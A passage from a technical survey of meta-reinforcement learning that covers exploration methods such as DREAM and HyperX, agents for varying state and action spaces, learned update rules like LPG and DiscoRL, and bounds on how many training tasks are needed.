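The first term is the return after adaptation. The second keeps the initial distributions close to a standard Gaussian, the distribution the agent has to start from in a new task. Gupta and colleagues also tried adapting θ in the inner loop, but this didn't improve performance.

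Experiments with MAESN used three families of tasks, each with 100 training tasks. A wheeled robot and a four-legged "ant" had to find a hidden goal, and a robotic hand had to discover which of several blocks to push to a target. On new tasks with sparse rewards, MAESN learned faster and reached higher returns than MAML, RL² and several methods that learned from scratch. Only MAESN adapted effectively with the ant. On the block task, ordinary RL from scratch came close to MAESN's final performance but took longer.

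As in PEARL's sparse-reward test, all the meta-learning methods received dense rewards during training. Gupta and colleagues explain that a task too hard to learn from scratch is also hard to learn from during meta-training. MAESN therefore improves task-exploration but relies on the designer to make meta-exploration easier by supplying a more helpful reward. Like MAML, it is poorly suited to the sign example because its inner loop learns only from rewards.

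### Separate policies: DREAM

DREAM breaks the circle by telling the agent the answer during training. Each training task M has a label, such as "kitchen 12". An encoder F turns the label into a vector z, and an exploitation policy π(a | s, z) learns to act on it. This policy can learn to open door 3 when z means "door 3" without anyone having read a sign. The encoder and the policy maximise

return − λ · I(z; M)

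where I is the mutual information between z and the label. The penalty removes details that don't affect the return. In a kitchen, z should keep the locations of the ingredients and drop the colour of the walls.

A separate exploration policy then learns to find out what z contains. A decoder q estimates z from the exploration trajectory so far, τ_t, and the policy's reward at each step is the improvement in that estimate:

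r_explore = E_{z ∼ F(z | M)}[ log q(z | τ_{t+1}) − log q(z | τ_t) ] − c

The constant c is a small penalty per step, which encourages the agent to finish quickly. If z only identifies the right door, reading the sign earns 2 bits of reward before the penalty, while opening a door earns about 0.81 bits on average. Reading is therefore the better choice even if the agent has never followed a sign.

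The decoder must learn what the sign means, but this takes far less data than learning it from reward. Each reading of the sign is labeled with the correct z, so it is a useful example whichever door the agent opens next. In a new task, the agent has no label. It spends one episode exploring, the decoder estimates z from what happened, and the exploitation policy acts on the estimate. To prepare for this, the exploitation policy trains on the decoder's estimates in every other trial.

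The paper proves that a perfectly trained DREAM agent earns as much reward in the exploitation episodes as an agent that already knows the task. The result holds if the exploration episode is long enough to reveal everything relevant to the task and no early action can prevent the agent from discovering it.

The experiments used one exploration and one exploitation episode per trial, and compared DREAM with E-RL², variBAD and IMPORT, which, like DREAM, uses labels. The researchers calculated the returns of perfect posterior sampling as an upper bound for PEARL. In two grid worlds, coloured buses led to unknown destinations and the agent had to reach one of four goals within 20 steps. One grid world also had grey buses that were never useful, and the other had a map showing where the coloured buses went.

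After a million training steps, DREAM explored optimally in both versions of the task. In one, it rode three of the four coloured buses, worked out the fourth by elimination and ignored the grey ones, and in the other it visited the map. E-RL² and IMPORT walked to the goal and earned no more than an agent that never explored. VariBAD took about 3 million steps to reach that same level. Posterior sampling fell short because the best policy for a known task rides only the bus it needs and ignores the map. Without the information penalty, DREAM wasted time on the grey buses.

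In a cooking task, the agent had to look into three fridges, each holding one of four ingredients. DREAM was nearly optimal even on the one arrangement of the 64 left out of training, while E-RL² received 3.8 times less reward. The last test was a 3D world seen through a camera, where a sign behind a barrier gave the colour of the object to collect. The agent received a reward of 1 for collecting the correct object and −1 for a wrong one. Only DREAM learned to walk round the barrier and read the sign. The other trained agents stayed away from all the objects and received about 0.

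These are strong results on tasks designed to require this kind of exploration. The averages come from three training runs, and the baselines were reimplemented with Q-learning, so their scores may not reflect the original implementations. The 3D test had only three tasks, so it shows that DREAM can learn to read a sign from images, but not that it can interpret unfamiliar signs.

DREAM's main drawbacks are that it needs task labels and an exploration episode in which rewards don't count. The labels can be crude, since giving each task three different labels at random made no difference to final performance on the map problem. The exploration episode is a bigger limitation, because the exploration reward ignores any task reward the agent gives up to get information. Suppose door 1 hides the reward 60% of the time and the other three doors share the rest equally. DREAM would still read the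 sign, because it reveals more than opening door 1. But if rewards count in all four episodes, opening door 1 first earns 3.2 on average, while reading the sign first earns 3. And if rewards are so rare that the exploitation policy fails even with the label, z contains nothing useful for the exploration policy to look for.

### Rewarding new beliefs: HyperX

HyperX needs neither labels nor free episodes. It adds two bonuses to variBAD's reward during training. The first rewards new hyperstates, which are combinations of a state s and a belief b:

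r_hyper(s, b) = ‖f(s, b) − g(s, b)‖²

Here g is a network with fixed random weights, and f learns to copy g's outputs on the hyperstates the agent visits. The difference between their outputs is small for familiar hyperstates and large for new ones. After the agent reads "3", the doors are familiar but the belief is new, so the agent gets a bonus for trying them again.

Early in training, however, variBAD's encoder hasn't learned to produce meaningful beliefs. If "3" and "4" lead to the same b, the agent has no reason to treat them differently. The second bonus therefore sends the agent to places where the model still makes errors:

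r_error = −E_{z ∼ b}[ log p(r_t | s_{t−1}, a_{t−1}, s_t, z) + log p(s_t | s_{t−1}, a_{t−1}, z) ]

The belief already includes the latest reward and state, so a well-trained model should be able to reproduce them, and this bonus shrinks as the model improves. The policy trains on

r + λ_h · r_hyper + λ_e · r_error

and the designer gradually reduces both weights so that the finished agent pursues only the real reward.

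Treasure Mountain tests whether an agent will accept a small penalty to get useful information. A treasure lies somewhere on a circle, and the agent can see its position only from a mountain in the middle, where walking carries a slightly larger penalty than on the surrounding ground. The agent has 100 steps. VariBAD and RL² always learned to walk around the circle until they found the treasure. HyperX learned to climb the mountain first in all ten training runs. With only the error bonus it did so in seven, and with only the hyperstate bonus it never did. Partway through training, the full agent stayed at the top of the mountain to collect the error bonus, so its return from the task itself fell before it rose.

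The clearest evidence about the bonuses comes from a harder half-cheetah problem. The robot must run either forwards or backwards, but gets no information about which direction is correct until it is 5 units from the start. It has 200 steps to choose a direction, find out if it was right and turn round if not. The researchers also tested an agent that received the exact belief.

| Agent | Average return |
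|---|---|
| VariBAD, RL², PEARL, ProMP and E-MAML | −1.1 to −0.1 |
| HyperX | 820 |
| HyperX, hyperstate bonus only | 462 |
| HyperX, error bonus only | −0.7 |
| Exact belief, no bonus | −3 |
| Exact belief, bonus for new states | 639 |
| Exact belief, bonus for new hyperstates | 824 |

Perfect inference was useless without a reason to explore. A bonus for new states helped, but some agents that ran the wrong way returned to the middle and stayed there because the states on the other side no longer counted as new. With the hyperstate bonus, those states counted as new again once the agent's belief had changed. MetaCURE's reward for information gain failed by itself in this test because it only led the robot to the point where it learned the direction. Adding the hyperstate bonus raised the return from −0.3 to 811. DREAM avoids that difficulty by training its exploitation policy with the label.

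Bonuses don't always help. VariBAD solved some popular sparse-reward problems without them, and on a sparse pick-and-place problem with a robot arm, both methods succeeded in only one of 20 training runs. The hyperstate bonus also rewards new information whether or not it is useful. If the belief records the colour of the kitchen walls, every new colour makes familiar states look new. Reducing the bonus weights stops the finished agent from seeking out such details, but it doesn't recover the training time spent on them. If the designer reduces the weights too soon, the agent may never find the better strategy.

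### Exploring for an unfamiliar reward: MetaBFM

All these methods learn to explore for the kinds of reward they trained on. Grigsby and colleagues address this with MetaBFM, a 2026 method that combines meta-RL with zero-shot RL, a way of training policies for many possible rewards without knowing the real one. Zero-shot RL learns a vector of features φ(s) for each state and treats every reward function as a weighted sum of them:

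r_z(s) = φ(s) · z

The method also learns successor features ψ(s, a, z), the discounted total of the features the agent can expect to collect by taking action a in state s and then following the policy for z. The value of an action is ψ(s, a, z) · z. This makes it possible to train a policy π(a | s, z) on many values of z using only reward-free experience.

To find the right z for a new task, standard zero-shot RL takes a large set of states with known rewards and minimises

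Σ_i ( r_i − φ(s_i) · z )²

A meta-RL agent has no such dataset. OptiBFM (2025) showed that the agent can collect the rewards itself and keep a belief over z. MetaBFM does this with Bayesian linear regression, which gives a Gaussian belief that narrows with each observed reward. At every step, the agent draws a z from this belief and acts on that z, as in posterior sampling.

With the four doors, φ could record which door the agent opened, so that z lists the reward behind each one. Suppose each entry of z starts with mean 0 and variance 1, and the regression assumes a noise variance of 0.01. If the agent finds a reward of 1 behind door 3, that door's entry moves to a mean of 0.99 with a variance of about 0.01, while the other entries don't change. There is still a 41% chance that the next draw gives another door a higher value, which would make the agent leave the reward it has found. An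 agent trained on the door tasks would have learned that only one door has a reward. The regression doesn't assume this, so it is slower here but can also handle a task where two doors have rewards.

Zero-shot RL normally works in one environment, and Grigsby and colleagues found that it collapsed when they trained it on several. MetaBFM therefore adds a transformer that infers the dynamics from the agent's history. It also trains a second value, Q_R, on a mixture of a curiosity reward r_i and the training tasks' own reward r_e:

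reward for Q_R = (1 − β) · r_i + β · r_e

The policy maximises

(1 − α) · ψ(s, a, z) · z + α · Q_R

and receives α and β as inputs, so the designer can change its behaviour after training.

| Setting | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| α = 0 | Pursues the reward inferred by regression |
| α = 1, β = 0 | Explores out of curiosity |
| α = 1, β = 1 | Acts as an ordinary meta-RL agent |

MetaBFM's curiosity reward combines novelty within the trial with errors in predicting the dynamics, much like HyperX's bonuses. HyperX removes its bonuses by the end of training, but MetaBFM can still explore for novelty in a new task. In a small grid world with sparse rewards, exploring first and then switching to the inferred reward worked better than pursuing the inferred reward throughout.

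The researchers trained a simulated two-legged walker with 10,000 bodies, always rewarding it for walking forwards. They then tested it on new bodies and new rewards. Used as an ordinary meta-RL agent, MetaBFM walked about as well as the baseline. The baseline failed to follow rewards for walking backwards, crouching or walking in a crouch. MetaBFM with regression kept improving well beyond the two episodes per trial used in training. In a navigation task with unknown wind, it also learned to reach goals in a direction absent from training, but needed more than 20 episodes to reach its best performance.

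After training on 45 families of robot-arm tasks, the method almost never succeeded on the five held-out families. It learned to move the arm to hidden targets in all 50 environments, but the researchers had placed those targets near positions the agent reached while exploring. These robot-arm results come from a single training run. The designer also has to choose α and β, and a poor choice could leave the agent exploring for too long or pursuing a bad estimate of z. The regression can't use the sign beside the doors, because reading it gives the same reward whatever number it shows.

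## Tasks with different state and action spaces

MetaBFM can pursue rewards it never trained on, but its networks still expect a fixed list of sensor readings and a fixed list of controls. Nearly all meta-RL methods have this limit. They assume that task i is an MDP

Mⁱ = (S, A, Pⁱ, P₀ⁱ, Rⁱ, γ, T)

in which only the quantities marked i can differ between tasks. Every task shares the state set S and the action set A, which excludes a robot cook that trains with one arm and then has to work with two.

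### Same size, different meaning

Suppose two robots each have eight motors, but their makers numbered the motors in different orders. An action is a list of eight numbers for both robots, so A is the same set and the assumption holds. But setting the first number to 0.5 bends a front hip on one robot and a back knee on the other. Formally, this is a difference in dynamics, because the same action has different effects. An agent could learn to handle it if the training tasks included many orderings. However, eight motors can be ordered in 40,320 ways, and an agent trained on only one ordering has never had to work out which motor each number controls.

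Whether the order matters depends on what the agent has learned. Suppose the four doors open with numbered buttons, and someone rewires the buttons between training and testing. An agent that tries one button after another still earns 2.5 on average over four episodes, but one that reads a 3 on the sign and presses button 3 may now open the wrong door.

### Where the assumption enters the networks

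Suppose a robot has 20 sensor readings and 8 motors, and its policy network has hidden layers of 100 units each. MAML learns starting values for the network's weights, including 2,000 in the first layer and 800 in the last. The network for a second robot with 26 readings and 12 motors needs 600 more weights in the first layer and 400 more in the last, and meta-training has produced no starting values for them.

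RL² receives the state, the last action, the reward and the end-of-episode flag, which make 30 numbers for the first robot and 40 for the second. PEARL's encoder takes a whole transition (s, a, r, s′), which is 49 numbers for the first robot and 65 for the second. VariBAD has this size mismatch in both its inputs and its outputs, because its decoder also predicts the next state.

*Introducing Symmetries to Black Box Meta Reinforcement Learning* (Kirsch, Flennerhag and colleagues, 2021) compares these designs with ordinary gradient-based learning. Backpropagation, the standard way to compute a network's gradients, applies the same rule to every weight, so it works for a network of any size. If the starting weights are drawn independently from one distribution, reordering the inputs or outputs also makes no difference on average. MAML keeps the same rule, but order matters because it learns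 a particular starting value for each weight.

In RL², each entry of the memory has its own trained weights, so the outer loop can give each one a different update rule. Kirsch and colleagues illustrate the risk of this with two-armed bandits in which the first arm usually gives a much higher reward. A recurrent network trained on them learns to pull the first arm regardless of the rewards it receives, which works well on the training distribution but fails completely when the second arm is better.

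### Padding, masking and text

The simplest way to handle state and action spaces of different sizes is to build the network for the largest task. Designers pad unused inputs with zeros and mask unavailable actions by setting their probability to zero. A network with eight outputs can then handle four doors by masking the last four outputs. It can't handle a ninth door, though, and if no training task has more than six doors, training never gives the weights for outputs 7 and 8 useful values.

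Padding also gives vectors the same length, but their entries can still mean different things in different tasks. The fifth input might be a knee angle on one robot and a battery level on another, so the network must infer which robot it is controlling before it can interpret that input.

Text can give inputs and outputs a shared meaning across tasks. A language-model agent can read a description of a puzzle or a shopping website and write its next action in words. "Open door 3" means the same thing even if two tasks encode that action differently. But someone has to write software that turns states into text and text into valid actions, and the agent can't use anything the description leaves out. Generating text is also slow for a robot that needs new motor commands many times a second.

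### A network of identical units: SymLA

Kirsch and colleagues changed the recurrent network itself. An ordinary layer with A inputs and B outputs has A × B weights. Their symmetric learning agent, SymLA, replaces each weight with a small recurrent network. All these small networks share the same trained parameters θ, but each has its own memory h_ab. Leaving out the messages that the layer sends back to itself, one update is

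h_ab ← f_θ(h_ab, o_a, u_b, r)

score of action b = Σ_a g_θ(h_ab)

Here o_a is the a-th number in the observation, u_b is 1 if the agent's last action was b and 0 otherwise, and r is the last reward. The layer repeats the update several times per environment step so that information can spread between the units.

A new sensor adds a row of units and a new motor adds a column, but neither adds any meta-parameters. The robot with 20 readings and 8 motors needs 160 units, and the larger one needs 312. The memories start at random values, so no input or action has a special role at the beginning of a trial.

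Evolution strategies train θ in the outer loop. On bandits, simple control problems and grid worlds, SymLA generalised better than a standard recurrent agent to different numbers of actions, reordered observations and actions, and substantially different tasks.

The symmetry prevents the agent from learning some useful facts. If the reward is behind door 1 in 90% of trials, an agent that opens door 1 first earns 3.8 on average over four episodes. SymLA can't tell door 1 from the others before opening it, so it can average at most 2.5. The sign wouldn't help either, because nothing in the architecture links the input for "3" to the action that opens door 3. The agent would have to learn that link again in every trial.

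### Actions without fixed labels: Headless-AD

*In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Variable Action Spaces* (2023) makes a related change to Algorithm Distillation, which trains a transformer to imitate the learning histories of another algorithm. The transformer normally ends in a linear layer with one output per action. The new version, Headless-AD, removes this layer and represents each action by a random vector, redrawn at every training step.

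A model without a fixed output for each action can produce a vector and compare it with the vectors of the available actions, however many there are. The action vectors contain no information about what the actions do, so the model has to infer this from the history in its context.

This flexibility has much the same drawback in Headless-AD as in SymLA. Even if one action always turns a robot left, the model has to relearn that in every new task.

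### One task module for several robot bodies

Robots with different bodies can still have the same goal, such as moving forwards at 2 metres per second. Meng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Reutilization in Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, use this to separate recognising the task from moving the body. Their method, ReMAP, first trains an encoder and a high-level policy on a simple simulated body, essentially a mass that can be pushed along. The encoder infers the task from the last 48 steps of states and rewards, without the actions, which would differ between bodies.

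Each real target body gets its own low-level controller, trained separately to follow commands. A command has one slot for each type of task, and the active slot contains the desired magnitude. With slots for velocity forwards, velocity backwards, goal ahead and goal behind, the command (2, 0, 0, 0) means that the robot should run forwards at 2 metres per second.

On a new body, a hand-written function reduces the robot's full state to quantities that the simple body also has, such as the position and velocity of the centre of mass. The frozen encoder and high-level policy use these to produce a command, and the body's own controller carries it out. Only a small network still learns. It sets how many steps to hold each command, because a heavy robot responds more slowly than a light one.

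Meng and colleagues tested ReMAP on four simulated bodies: a one-legged hopper, a two-legged walker, a half-cheetah and a four-legged ant. All four followed position and velocity targets using the same frozen task module. On the half-cheetah, they also compared ReMAP with RL², PEARL, CEMRL and MELTS. The last two sort tasks into clusters; CEMRL fixes the number in advance, while MELTS infers it. The table gives the mean squared tracking error over a whole run, so lower is better.

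| Method | Goal position | Velocity |
|---|---|---|
| PEARL | 52.21 | 4.55 |
| RL² | 41.35 | 4.26 |
| MELTS | 20.24 | 0.32 |
| CEMRL | 19.68 | 0.32 |
| ReMAP | 2.16 | 0.34 |

ReMAP needed about 38 million interactions for all four bodies together, compared with 160 million for MELTS, which has to learn the tasks and the movements again for each body.

The advantage on goal positions is large, but ReMAP may have had an easier problem. It updates the size m of each command by

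m ← m + α · (m* − m)

where m* is the target and the high-level policy chooses α, a number between 0 and 1. The target is an input to this formula. The task module therefore has to recognise the type of task and decide how quickly to approach the target, but it doesn't have to discover how far or how fast the robot should go. RL² and PEARL are designed to infer that from rewards.

ReMAP also requires much of the learning to be done separately for each body. The controllers for the hopper and the walker needed about 3,000 rounds of training, ten times as many as those for the half-cheetah and the ant. Meng and colleagues limit the method to tasks whose goals don't depend on the body, such as running to a point. This excludes manipulation tasks defined by a particular robot's hand.

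### An update rule that never reads the state: LPG

A more general solution is to learn the rule that trains an agent and choose the agent's network separately for each task. The rule can work in any environment if its inputs are available to every agent, such as rewards and the probabilities of the agent's chosen actions. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh et al., 2020) introduced such a rule, called Learned Policy Gradient (LPG).

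An LPG agent has two outputs in each state. The first is an ordinary policy π(a | s). The second, y(s), is a list of 30 numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. The designers don't decide what these numbers should predict. At each step, the rule receives

x_t = [ r_t, d_t, γ, π(a_t | s_t), y(s_t), y(s_{t+1}) ]

where d_t marks the end of an episode and γ is the discount factor. The state and the action are missing from this list. The rule receives only the probability that the agent gave to the action it took.

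The rule is an LSTM that processes a trajectory of 20 steps from last to first, so its output for each step can take account of the rewards that followed. For each step it outputs a number π̂ and a target ŷ for the prediction. With φ for the agent's weights, the agent then moves in the direction

Δφ ∝ E[ π̂ · ∇log π_φ(a | s) − α_y · ∇KL( y_φ(s) ‖ ŷ ) ]

The first term is the ordinary policy gradient with the return replaced by π̂, which LPG learns. The second term moves the agent's prediction towards ŷ, and α_y controls the strength of this update.

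Suppose an agent opens one of the four doors with probability 0.25 and finds the reward. The rule receives the reward of 1 and the probability 0.25, but not which door the agent opened. If the rule outputs a positive π̂, backpropagation raises the probability of the right door, because the gradient of log π is computed for the action the agent took. With 50 doors, the rule would receive 0.02 instead of 0.25 but could otherwise work the same way.

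The predictions matter because episodes in the training environments lasted up to 2,000 steps, while the rule receives only 20 at a time. Hand-designed algorithms handle this with a value function, which estimates future reward, and with bootstrapping, which uses the estimate for a later state to improve the estimate for an earlier one. LPG has to discover something similar by learning both what y should contain and how to use it, since y has no influence on the agent's behaviour at first.

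### From grid worlds to Atari

Oh and colleagues trained LPG on 15 kinds of small environment. Ten were grid worlds with objects to collect or avoid, and five were chains in which the first action determines a reward at the end. The outer loop ran 960 agents in parallel for about 10 billion steps in total. When an agent's training ended, a new agent with fresh weights started in a new environment. The whole run took about a day on 16 specialised processor cores.

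Different environments needed different learning rates, which gave the rule contradictory training signals. A bandit algorithm found suitable settings for each environment during meta-training, but a person still has to choose these settings for a new environment.

LPG did better on most of the training environments than A2C, the hand-designed actor-critic algorithm that trained it in the outer loop. A version given a conventional value function, which learned only how to update the policy, did much worse. A small network given only y could estimate the true value of states in new grid worlds almost as well as one given a conventional value estimate. It could also estimate values for shorter horizons, which wasn't possible from the single number of a conventional estimate.

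They then used the frozen LPG rule to train new agents on Atari games. The rule had been trained only on toy problems, while the Atari agents had much larger networks, received images and used a different set of actions. The agents scored higher than humans on 14 of the 57 games. LPG was still behind A2C overall, though it did better on a few games, such as Tutankham. It learned slowly on Breakout and settled on a poor policy in Yars' Revenge.

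This is strong evidence that a learned rule can transfer between very different state and action spaces. However, the researchers used two Atari games, Breakout and Boxing, to choose the best version of the rule and its settings. They also added a baseline to the agent's update for Atari. Performance improved as they added training environments, especially the delayed-reward chains.

### DiscoRL

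DeepMind's DiscoRL, published in *Nature* in 2025, trains a rule of this kind on much harder environments. The project's web page, *disco rl* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025), describes a neural network that defines the loss function for an agent's policy and predictions. As in LPG, some of the predictions have no preassigned meaning.

*GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026) explains that DiscoRL's rule outputs the action probabilities the agent should have had, along with targets for its predictions, and each update moves the agent towards them. LPG, by contrast, gives only a single number for the action the agent took. DiscoRL's rule also has a recurrent memory that persists across updates throughout an agent's training.

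The DeepMind researchers produced two versions. They trained Disco57 on 57 Atari games and tested it on two collections of environments it hadn't seen, ProcGen and DMLab-30. They trained Disco103 on all three sets of environments. They tested both versions on three further games, Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban. They report results that beat or compete with the state of the art on several benchmarks, and that performance improved as they added more varied and complex training environments. Some of the learned predictions anticipated large rewards and how random the agent's policy would soon be.

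Training Disco57 and Disco103 took much more computation than training LPG. According to Gaspard, Disco57 reached its best reported rule after about 34 billion steps of Atari play, and Disco103 used 2,048 processor cores for 60 hours.

Gaspard also tested the released Disco103 under conditions very different from its training. The agents were small networks that received short lists of numbers instead of images and trained for 4 million steps. The comparison included DQN, a hand-designed algorithm that learns the value of each action, and GREMLIN, a rule that Gaspard trained with DiscoRL's procedure on 16 games generated by random neural networks. The scores are averages over five agents.

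| Game | Untrained rule | GREMLIN | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −499 | −227 | −97 | −82 |
| LunarLander | −185 | 47 | 94 | 188 |
| Breakout | 1.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| Space Invaders | 150 | 178 | 220 | 297 |
| Q*bert | 161 | 282 | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 75 | 189 | 441 | 389 |

Disco103 beat DQN on two games and lost on four, so its advantage on large benchmarks doesn't carry over to every kind of agent. Its training included the four Atari games, but only as images. GREMLIN didn't beat DQN on any of the six games, but it clearly transferred between state and action spaces. Its training games all had four actions and 33 inputs, and it still improved on the untrained rule in all six test games, which had between 3 and 18 actions and up to 128 inputs.

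### When rewards or actions change their meaning

A rule that takes rewards as input also depends on their scale. In *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, Luo (2026) multiplied all the rewards in Catch, a simple game with a paddle and a falling ball, by factors from 0.001 to 1,000. Across this whole range, Disco103 achieved at least 80% of the possible improvement over random play. When Luo reset the rule's recurrent memory to zero after each update, the rule reached that level only for factors from 1 to 1,000. The memory therefore helps the rule handle small rewards.

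Luo also reversed the effects of the actions partway through training, which changed what the actions did but not the size of the spaces. In a small version of Breakout, Disco103's return was 9.8 before the reversal and 8.8 at the end of training, while A2C and PPO ended at about 5.2 and 5.3. In Catch, Disco103 recovered much better than DQN when DQN trained on a larger store of old experience, much of it from before the reversal. When both stores were the same size, DQN did slightly better. Part of the learned rule's apparent advantage therefore came from how quickly the agents discarded old data.

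### Why every new task needs long training

An LPG or DiscoRL agent starts each task with random weights. The meta-learned rule determines how those weights change, but it doesn't contain a policy or any knowledge of the particular environment. The agent has to learn from its own experience what its observations mean and what its actions do. If the input is images, it also has to learn to recognise objects. It learns all this through many small gradient steps.

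RL² and PEARL avoid this work because their outer loops train the policy itself. When a new task begins, the policy can already move a half-cheetah and only has to infer which way to run. This is possible because the body is the same in every task, whereas a rule that has to work for any body can't encode movements specific to one.

The recurrent network of Wang and colleagues learned a new bandit within 100 choices, whereas LPG's agents trained for between 1 million and 30 million steps in each environment, and DiscoRL's for between 20 million and 200 million. In Gaspard's Acrobot test, agents trained by GREMLIN almost never reached the goal after 500,000 steps, but four out of five had learned to reach it after 4 million. The rules learned by LPG, DiscoRL and GREMLIN belong to many-shot meta-RL, and the natural comparison is with hand-designed algorithms like PPO.

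### The bias from training on short stretches

Long training in each task also makes the rule itself hard to train. Let φ₀ be an agent's random starting weights and φ_N its weights after N updates. LPG's stated goal is to maximise

J(θ) = E[ G(φ_N) ]

where θ is the parameters of the rule and G is the expected return at the end of the agent's training. To find the meta-gradient, the outer loop would have to differentiate through all N updates. Each update uses 1,280 steps of experience, so an agent that trains for 30 million steps makes about 23,000 of them.

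Storing that many updates takes too much memory, so Oh and colleagues differentiate through only five at a time. For each set of five, the outer loop treats the agent's current weights φ_j as fixed and adjusts the rule to improve G(φ_{j+5}). The gradient therefore leaves out any effects of the rule that appear after those five updates.

One rule might raise an agent's return from 0 to 0.3 in the first five updates but then leave it stuck at 0.5. A second rule might keep the agent exploring, so that its return is only 0.1 after five updates but eventually reaches 0.9. The first rule looks better if the two are judged on those five updates. Judging them on later stretches doesn't correct the mistake, because each stretch starts from the weights the agent already has and doesn't account for whether earlier updates could have led to better ones.

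LPG's learned predictions don't solve this problem. They help the rule account for rewards that come later in an episode, after the 20 steps it receives, but the bias concerns later stages of the agent's training. Oh and colleagues add a term to the outer loop that rewards the rule for keeping the agent's policy random. This discourages early commitment, but someone has to choose how much randomness to reward.

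Longer stretches reduce the bias but require more computation. DiscoRL uses several techniques to make large meta-gradient calculations practical, including recomputing some intermediate results to save memory.

Evolution strategies avoid this bias by scoring an agent's entire training run, but they need a separate run for every noisy copy of the rule.

### Other ways to find a learning rule

Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, compared several ways to produce the learned parts of an RL algorithm. Besides LPG, they studied a learned replacement for the part of PPO that limits policy changes, and learned optimisers, which convert gradients into weight updates. These optimisers handle each weight separately, so they too can train networks of any size.

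They started with black-box learning, in which evolution or meta-gradients train a neural network to act as the rule. They also tried distillation, in which a second network learns to reproduce the first one's outputs, and symbolic distillation, which searches for a formula that reproduces them. Finally, they gave a language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, a hand-designed algorithm and asked it to propose better ones in code, showing it how each proposal had performed. The table summarises their assessment.

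| Method | New environment data | Easy to interpret? | Handles many inputs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box learning | A lot | No | Best |
| Distillation into a network | None | No | Well |
| Symbolic distillation | None | Partly | Badly |
| Language-model proposals | A little | Yes | Moderately |

For the PPO component, which has few inputs, the language model's proposals did worst in the training environments and best in new ones. They stayed close to PPO, which already works in many settings. For a simple optimiser, the language model did best in both training and new environments. But it failed badly on a feed-forward version of OPEN, an optimiser with extra inputs that black-box learning could use, such as how long training has run and whether a neuron has stopped responding. Goldie and colleagues expect their recommendations to change as models improve, and o3-mini is now an old model.

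The language model also had an advantage over the neural networks because its optimisers used a learning rate tuned separately for each test environment, which requires extra training runs there. The language model also needs a good algorithm to start from. The researchers couldn't find a suitable one for LPG, whose predictions have no fixed meaning, so they left LPG out of that comparison.

Goldie and colleagues distilled LPG into another network without any new environment data, which raised its average score when they moved it from grid worlds to a set of small Atari-like games. The improvement was uncertain when the new network was the same size as the old one. Distillation worked badly for a recurrent version of OPEN, whose memory runs through an agent's entire training. The copy learned from sequences of at most 100 steps, while a real training run can have tens of thousands. They trained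 each rule only once because of the compute required, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

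## How many training tasks are needed, and what happens outside them

A Bayes-optimal policy is the best one for a whole task distribution, but an agent usually trains on a finite sample from it. PEARL, for example, was trained on 100 target speeds for the half-cheetah. This raises the question of how many training tasks an agent needs before it does well on new tasks from the same distribution. How it performs on tasks from outside that distribution is a separate question.

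In the four-door example, if a designer draws ten training tasks at random, there is a 22% chance that at least one door never hides the reward. If door 4 is left out, the agent always finds the reward behind one of the first three doors, so it never learns what to do when all three are empty. With 30 draws, the chance of a door being left out falls below 0.1%.

### What the theory guarantees

Tamar, Soudry and Zisselman (2021), in *Regularization Guarantees Generalization in Bayesian Reinforcement Learning through Algorithmic Stability*, bounded the reward an agent loses on new tasks because it trained on only N of them. They assume that the numbers of states, actions and possible rewards are finite, that the designer draws the N tasks independently, and that the agent can practise in each without limit. They also assume that training finds the best policy for the sample. With probability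 at least 1 − δ, the loss compared with the Bayes-optimal policy is then at most

C · T · √( 2 · ln(2P/δ) / N )

where C is the largest reward in one step, T is the number of steps in a trial and P is the number of possible policies. P is enormous, because a policy has to choose an action for every possible history. With two states, two actions and two rewards, there are about 8^T histories. For a trial of ten steps, N would have to exceed a billion before the bound guaranteed anything.

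Tamar and colleagues also proved that some distributions need exponentially many tasks. In their example, each task has its own code of T binary digits, which the agent can read from the states it passes through. Only the last action affects the reward, and the right action depends on the code. If the codes have ten digits, so that 1,024 are possible, and the designer draws 1,024 training tasks at random, any given code has a 37% chance of never appearing. An agent that meets that code later has no basis for choosing the last action.

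This example is hard because the agent has a single episode and the codes have no pattern. With several episodes, the agent could try an action, see the reward and choose correctly from then on, regardless of its training. The bounds improve when tasks have more in common. For a finite set of tasks, adding a penalty against extreme action probabilities gives a bound that doesn't grow exponentially with T, although that bound gets worse if some tasks are rare. The penalty helps because it makes the learned policy depend less on any single training task.

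### Growth with the number of parameters

Rimon, Tamar and Adler (2022), in *Meta Reinforcement Learning with Finite Training Tasks*, describe each task by d numbers, such as a target speed and the friction of the ground. They first estimate the distribution of these numbers from n training tasks, then find the best policy for the estimated distribution. If the true distribution is smooth and covers a limited range, the loss is, with high probability, at most

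constant · T · (ln n / n)^(1/(2 + d))

This grows only linearly with the length of the trial, but the number of tasks needed grows exponentially with d. If ten values are enough to cover each parameter, a grid needs 10 tasks for one parameter, 1,000 for three and a million for six. Ignoring the logarithm in the formula, halving the bound takes about 8 times as many tasks with one parameter, 32 times with three and 4,096 times with ten.

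The number of training tasks needed depends on how many independent ways the tasks differ. For example, a goal on a semicircle can be in infinitely many places, but a single angle describes its position. Rimon and colleagues prove a similar bound for tasks with many parameters when nearly all the variation lies in a few directions.

*A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a later version of Beck and colleagues' survey, says such results explain why meta-RL works for narrow task distributions but not for broad ones. That goes a little too far, because an upper bound on the loss doesn't show that an agent needs that many tasks. Duan and colleagues' random MDPs had 500 free parameters, and RL² still did well on new MDPs. Those parameters were independent, so the network could presumably learn a general way to use what it observed without learning a 500-dimensional distribution. Distributions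 like the binary codes allow no such shortcut, and a designer can't tell from d alone which kind of distribution they have.

### Training on imagined tasks

To estimate the distribution, Rimon and colleagues use kernel density estimation, which places a small Gaussian "bump" on each training task x_i and averages them:

p̂(x) = (1/n) · Σ_i N(x; x_i, h²)

Drawing from p̂ means picking a training task at random and changing it slightly. The width h controls the size of the change. If h is too small, the agent just sees the training tasks again, and if it is too large, many imagined tasks could never occur.

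In practice, the agent rarely has access to the numbers that describe a task, so Rimon and colleagues use variBAD's task vectors z instead. They place the bumps on the z vectors from the ends of episodes, draw new vectors from them, and use variBAD's decoder to generate the rewards and next states. The policy trains on these "dream environments" as well as the real ones.

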